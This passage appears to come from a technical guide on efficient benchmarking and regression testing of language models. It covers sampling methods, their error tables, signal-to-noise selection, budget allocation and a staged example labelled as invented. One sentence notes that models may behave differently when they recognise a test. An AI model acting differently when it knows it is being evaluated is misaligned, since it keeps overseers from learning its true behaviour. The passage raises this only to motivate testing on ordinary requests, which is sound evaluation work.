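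Most such methods were developed to compare different models, but *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied one data-analysis agent as its developers kept changing it. The study had 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark over 52 days, and used the first half to choose questions and the second half to test the choices. The table gives the average error in the estimated score, in percentage points.

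| Questions run | Random | Spread evenly over difficulty | Anchors | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 2.77 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.46 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 2.12 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.79 |

An adaptive test that allowed for several separate abilities did better still, with an error of 1.03 points on 200 questions. She and Lin nevertheless adopted the fixed set spread across difficulty levels, because it was simpler to run and gave every version the same questions. Two versions that take an adaptive test may get different questions, which would prevent an evaluator who suspects a change from comparing them item by item.

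The developers could also save money by not rerunning questions whose results never varied, but this worked badly when She and Lin tried it. Their most cautious version reused a result only if it had been the same in every run of the past week. It skipped 18% of the questions, or about 95, and the average error was still 0.81 points, so the number of passes among those 95 questions was typically off by about four. The developers also can't find a fault on a question they don't rerun.

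Other recent methods try to get more from stored results. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) uses which wrong option a model chose, and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) can use results from earlier models that answered different questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on whole benchmarks and estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much prediction methods disagree. However, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that neither of its two selection rules based on item response theory reliably beat random selection at recovering the models' full ranking, at any size it tested.

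### When the new version is unlike earlier models

All of these predictions depend on the new model resembling the earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. A method could see the earlier models' results on every item but the new model's results on only 50. In one set of tests, the researchers divided the models into earlier and new ones at random. In the other, the earlier models were the worst half and the new ones were the best 30%. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points:

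| Method | Models divided at random | New models better than all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor items | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory combined with anchors | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression is fitted on earlier models to predict the full score from the score on 50 items. It was one of the best methods for models similar to those earlier ones, but for better models its error was nearly three times that of a plain average. More data barely reduced that error, which was still 11.1 points with 200 items, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

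Zhang and colleagues tested models that were better than their predecessors, not damaged ones, so we can only infer that the methods would also fail on a suspected decline. One reason to think so is that most methods tended to make larger errors when a model's pattern of right and wrong answers was less like that of earlier models, and a fault in one subject would change that pattern. But an updated model probably resembles its predecessor far more than the best models in the study resembled the worst. She and Lin's fixed set also worked on five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.47 points on 200 questions. But they recommend choosing the questions again after any substantial change, and they didn't measure how often a partial test misses a decline or shows one that didn't happen.

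The last method in the table held up because it corrects its own mistakes. It predicts the new model's result on every item, then uses the 50 real results to adjust the average. If $\bar y_S$ is the new model's average on the sampled items, and $\bar p_S$ and $\bar p_{\text{all}}$ are the average predictions for the sampled items and for the whole benchmark, the estimate is

$$\bar y_S + (\bar p_{\text{all}} - \bar p_S).$$

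If the predicted score is 65% on the sample and 62% on the whole benchmark, the sample was probably a little easy, so a score of 60% on the sample gives an estimate of 57% for the whole benchmark. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, but don't make it consistently too high or too low.

An evaluator checking for a change can use the old version's results as predictions of the new version's. The new version's estimated score is then the old version's full score plus the average change on a random sample of items, which makes this a paired comparison. The estimate is more precise the more similar the two versions' results are, and it remains valid however much the new version has changed.

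Predictive sets are especially likely to miss a fault that affects one subject. Each anchor represents a group of questions that earlier models tended to pass or fail together, so a law question can represent a group that includes physics questions. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions are about physics and the evaluator chooses 20 anchors without regard to subject. The chance that none of them is about physics is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, and in that case the physics score could fall to zero without changing the estimate. Item response theory with a single ability can lead to the opposite error. If the model fails the physics questions in the set, its estimated ability falls, which also lowers its predicted scores in law and history.

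### Signal and noise

A developer can also choose whole benchmarks, or parts of them, by how well they distinguish between models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores at the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training), also divided by the average. If models score between 40 and 60 with an average of 50, and one model's scores at its last few checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point, the signal is 0.4, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

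To find out which benchmarks help developers choose training data, Heineman and colleagues trained small models on each of 25 collections of text. They then checked whether the small models' ranking matched the ranking of billion-parameter models trained on the same collections. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the rankings agreed, while neither signal nor noise alone was closely related to it.

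Using fewer tasks can raise the ratio. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios made decisions 2.6 percentage points more accurate than using the full test. Some of the discarded subjects were flawed. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

These were decisions about training data for models much smaller than commercial ones. The noise comes from training, which users of a finished model can't observe. They could instead measure variation between repeated runs of the model, but the correlation of 0.79 might not hold for that measure.

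A larger problem is that signal measures how much past models differed, but a fault can appear where they never did. For example, if every earlier model answered in the language of the question, a check for this would have no signal and an evaluator would drop it. Yet on one test, the model that got worse in Indic languages had mostly stopped answering in them. Adaptive tests have the same weakness, because an item that a model will almost certainly get right gives almost no information about its ability.

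Easy items are useful for finding faults because an unchanged model hardly ever fails them. Suppose a model normally fails each of 30 easy items 0.5% of the time. The chance of two or more failures is then about 1%. If a fault raises the failure rate on each item to 10%, that chance rises to 82%. An evaluator should therefore keep some easy items from every stratum, even though they are useless for ranking models.

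### More runs or more tasks?

Once the evaluator has decided what kinds of task to use, they have to divide the budget between new tasks and repeated runs. Let $c_t$ be the cost of preparing a new task and $c_r$ the cost of a run, here meaning one attempt by each version. Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of the true change from task to task, and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the measured change from run to run. With $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each, the total cost is $n(c_t + Kc_r)$ and the variance of the average change is $(\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_r^2/K)/n$. For a given budget, the variance is smallest when

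$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\times\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_t^2}}.$$

Suppose a new task costs as much as 20 runs, perhaps because an expert has to write it and check the grading. If the standard deviations are 20 points for runs and 4 for tasks, the best number of runs per task is $\sqrt{20 \times 25}$, or about 22. The table shows what an evaluator could do with a budget equal to the cost of 4,200 runs.

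| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error of the average change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.44 points |
| 10 | 140 | 0.63 points |
| 22 | 100 | 0.58 points |
| 50 | 60 | 0.63 points |
| 100 | 35 | 0.76 points |

Anything from 10 to 50 runs gives nearly the same precision, so rough estimates of the costs and standard deviations are good enough. But 22 runs would be too many for some kinds of test. For short questions like the physics items, if the standard deviation between runs is about twice that between items, as Wang found on MATH500, the best number of runs per item is about nine when a new item costs as much as 20 runs, and two when it costs as much as one.

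If the price of a run falls by three quarters, the best number of runs per task doubles to about 45. Even with those extra runs, the same budget now pays for 134 tasks instead of 100, and the evaluator should add the extra tasks. With only 100 tasks, differences between tasks would keep the standard error from falling below $4/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.4 points, even if runs were free and unlimited.

### Testing a ten-point fall in stages

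The model doesn't change in most weeks, so running a large stratified sample every time a score drops would be wasteful. An evaluator can start with small tests and continue only if the results justify it. As an example, suppose the 50 items in the earlier ten-point fall, which had a p-value of 0.18, were physics questions. Suppose also that the evaluator works for a company that uses the model in its product, and that the provider still offers the old version under a fixed name. The results are invented, and the standard errors assume the same noise as in the short-question example.

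An evaluator runs a one-token probe of the endpoint, which costs almost nothing. The probe detects a change, so the evaluator continues. If it had found no change, the evaluator would have looked for a fault in the harness instead.

The evaluator reruns the same 50 items ten times on each version, directly through the endpoint, and ignores the original results. The old version averages 79% and the new one 70%. The nine-point fall has a standard error of 1.7 points from run-to-run variation, so the new version really is worse on these items. The evaluator had planned to stop if the fall was less than two standard errors, so they continue.

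The evaluator next tests fresh items from the suspect slice, running each version three times on 200 physics questions that played no part in raising the suspicion. The score falls by seven points, with a standard error of 2.0. The evaluator concludes that the model has got worse at this kind of physics question and revises the estimated drop from ten points to seven. If the fresh items had shown no fall, the evaluator would have looked for something peculiar to the original 50 questions, such as a faulty answer key.

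**Slices expected to change and slices expected not to.** Most of the new failures involve arithmetic, but some of the failed answers are also unusually short. Before testing anything else, the evaluator writes down what each explanation predicts for three other slices:

| Slice | Worse at calculation | Answers too short | Whole model worse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry calculations | Fall | Little change | Fall | −8 points |
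| Physics explanations | Little change | Fall | Fall | +1 point |
| Long legal answers | Little change | Fall | Fall | −1 point |

Each slice has 100 items and three runs per version, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The fall in chemistry is statistically significant after correcting for three tests. The 95% intervals for the other two slices exclude a fall of seven points, but not a smaller one. The results fit the first explanation best, so the evaluator moves calculations back to the old version and uses the new one for other work until the last test is complete.

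The evaluator chose the earlier slices by guesswork and may have missed something. The final test therefore uses 1,000 of the company's own requests, stratified by domain, language and length, and runs each request twice on each version. Using ordinary requests also helps because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The company has decided in advance to return to the old version for everything if the average falls by four points or more.

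The weighted average falls by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.4 to a rise of 1.0. Calculations make up 15% of the company's requests, and a seven-point fall on those alone would lower the average by about one point. The company therefore keeps the new version for everything except calculations. Among the 11 strata without calculations, the largest fall is six points, or 1.5 standard errors. If none of the 11 had changed, the worst would typically show a fall of about that size by chance, so the evaluator only sets aside fresh items from that stratum for the next test.
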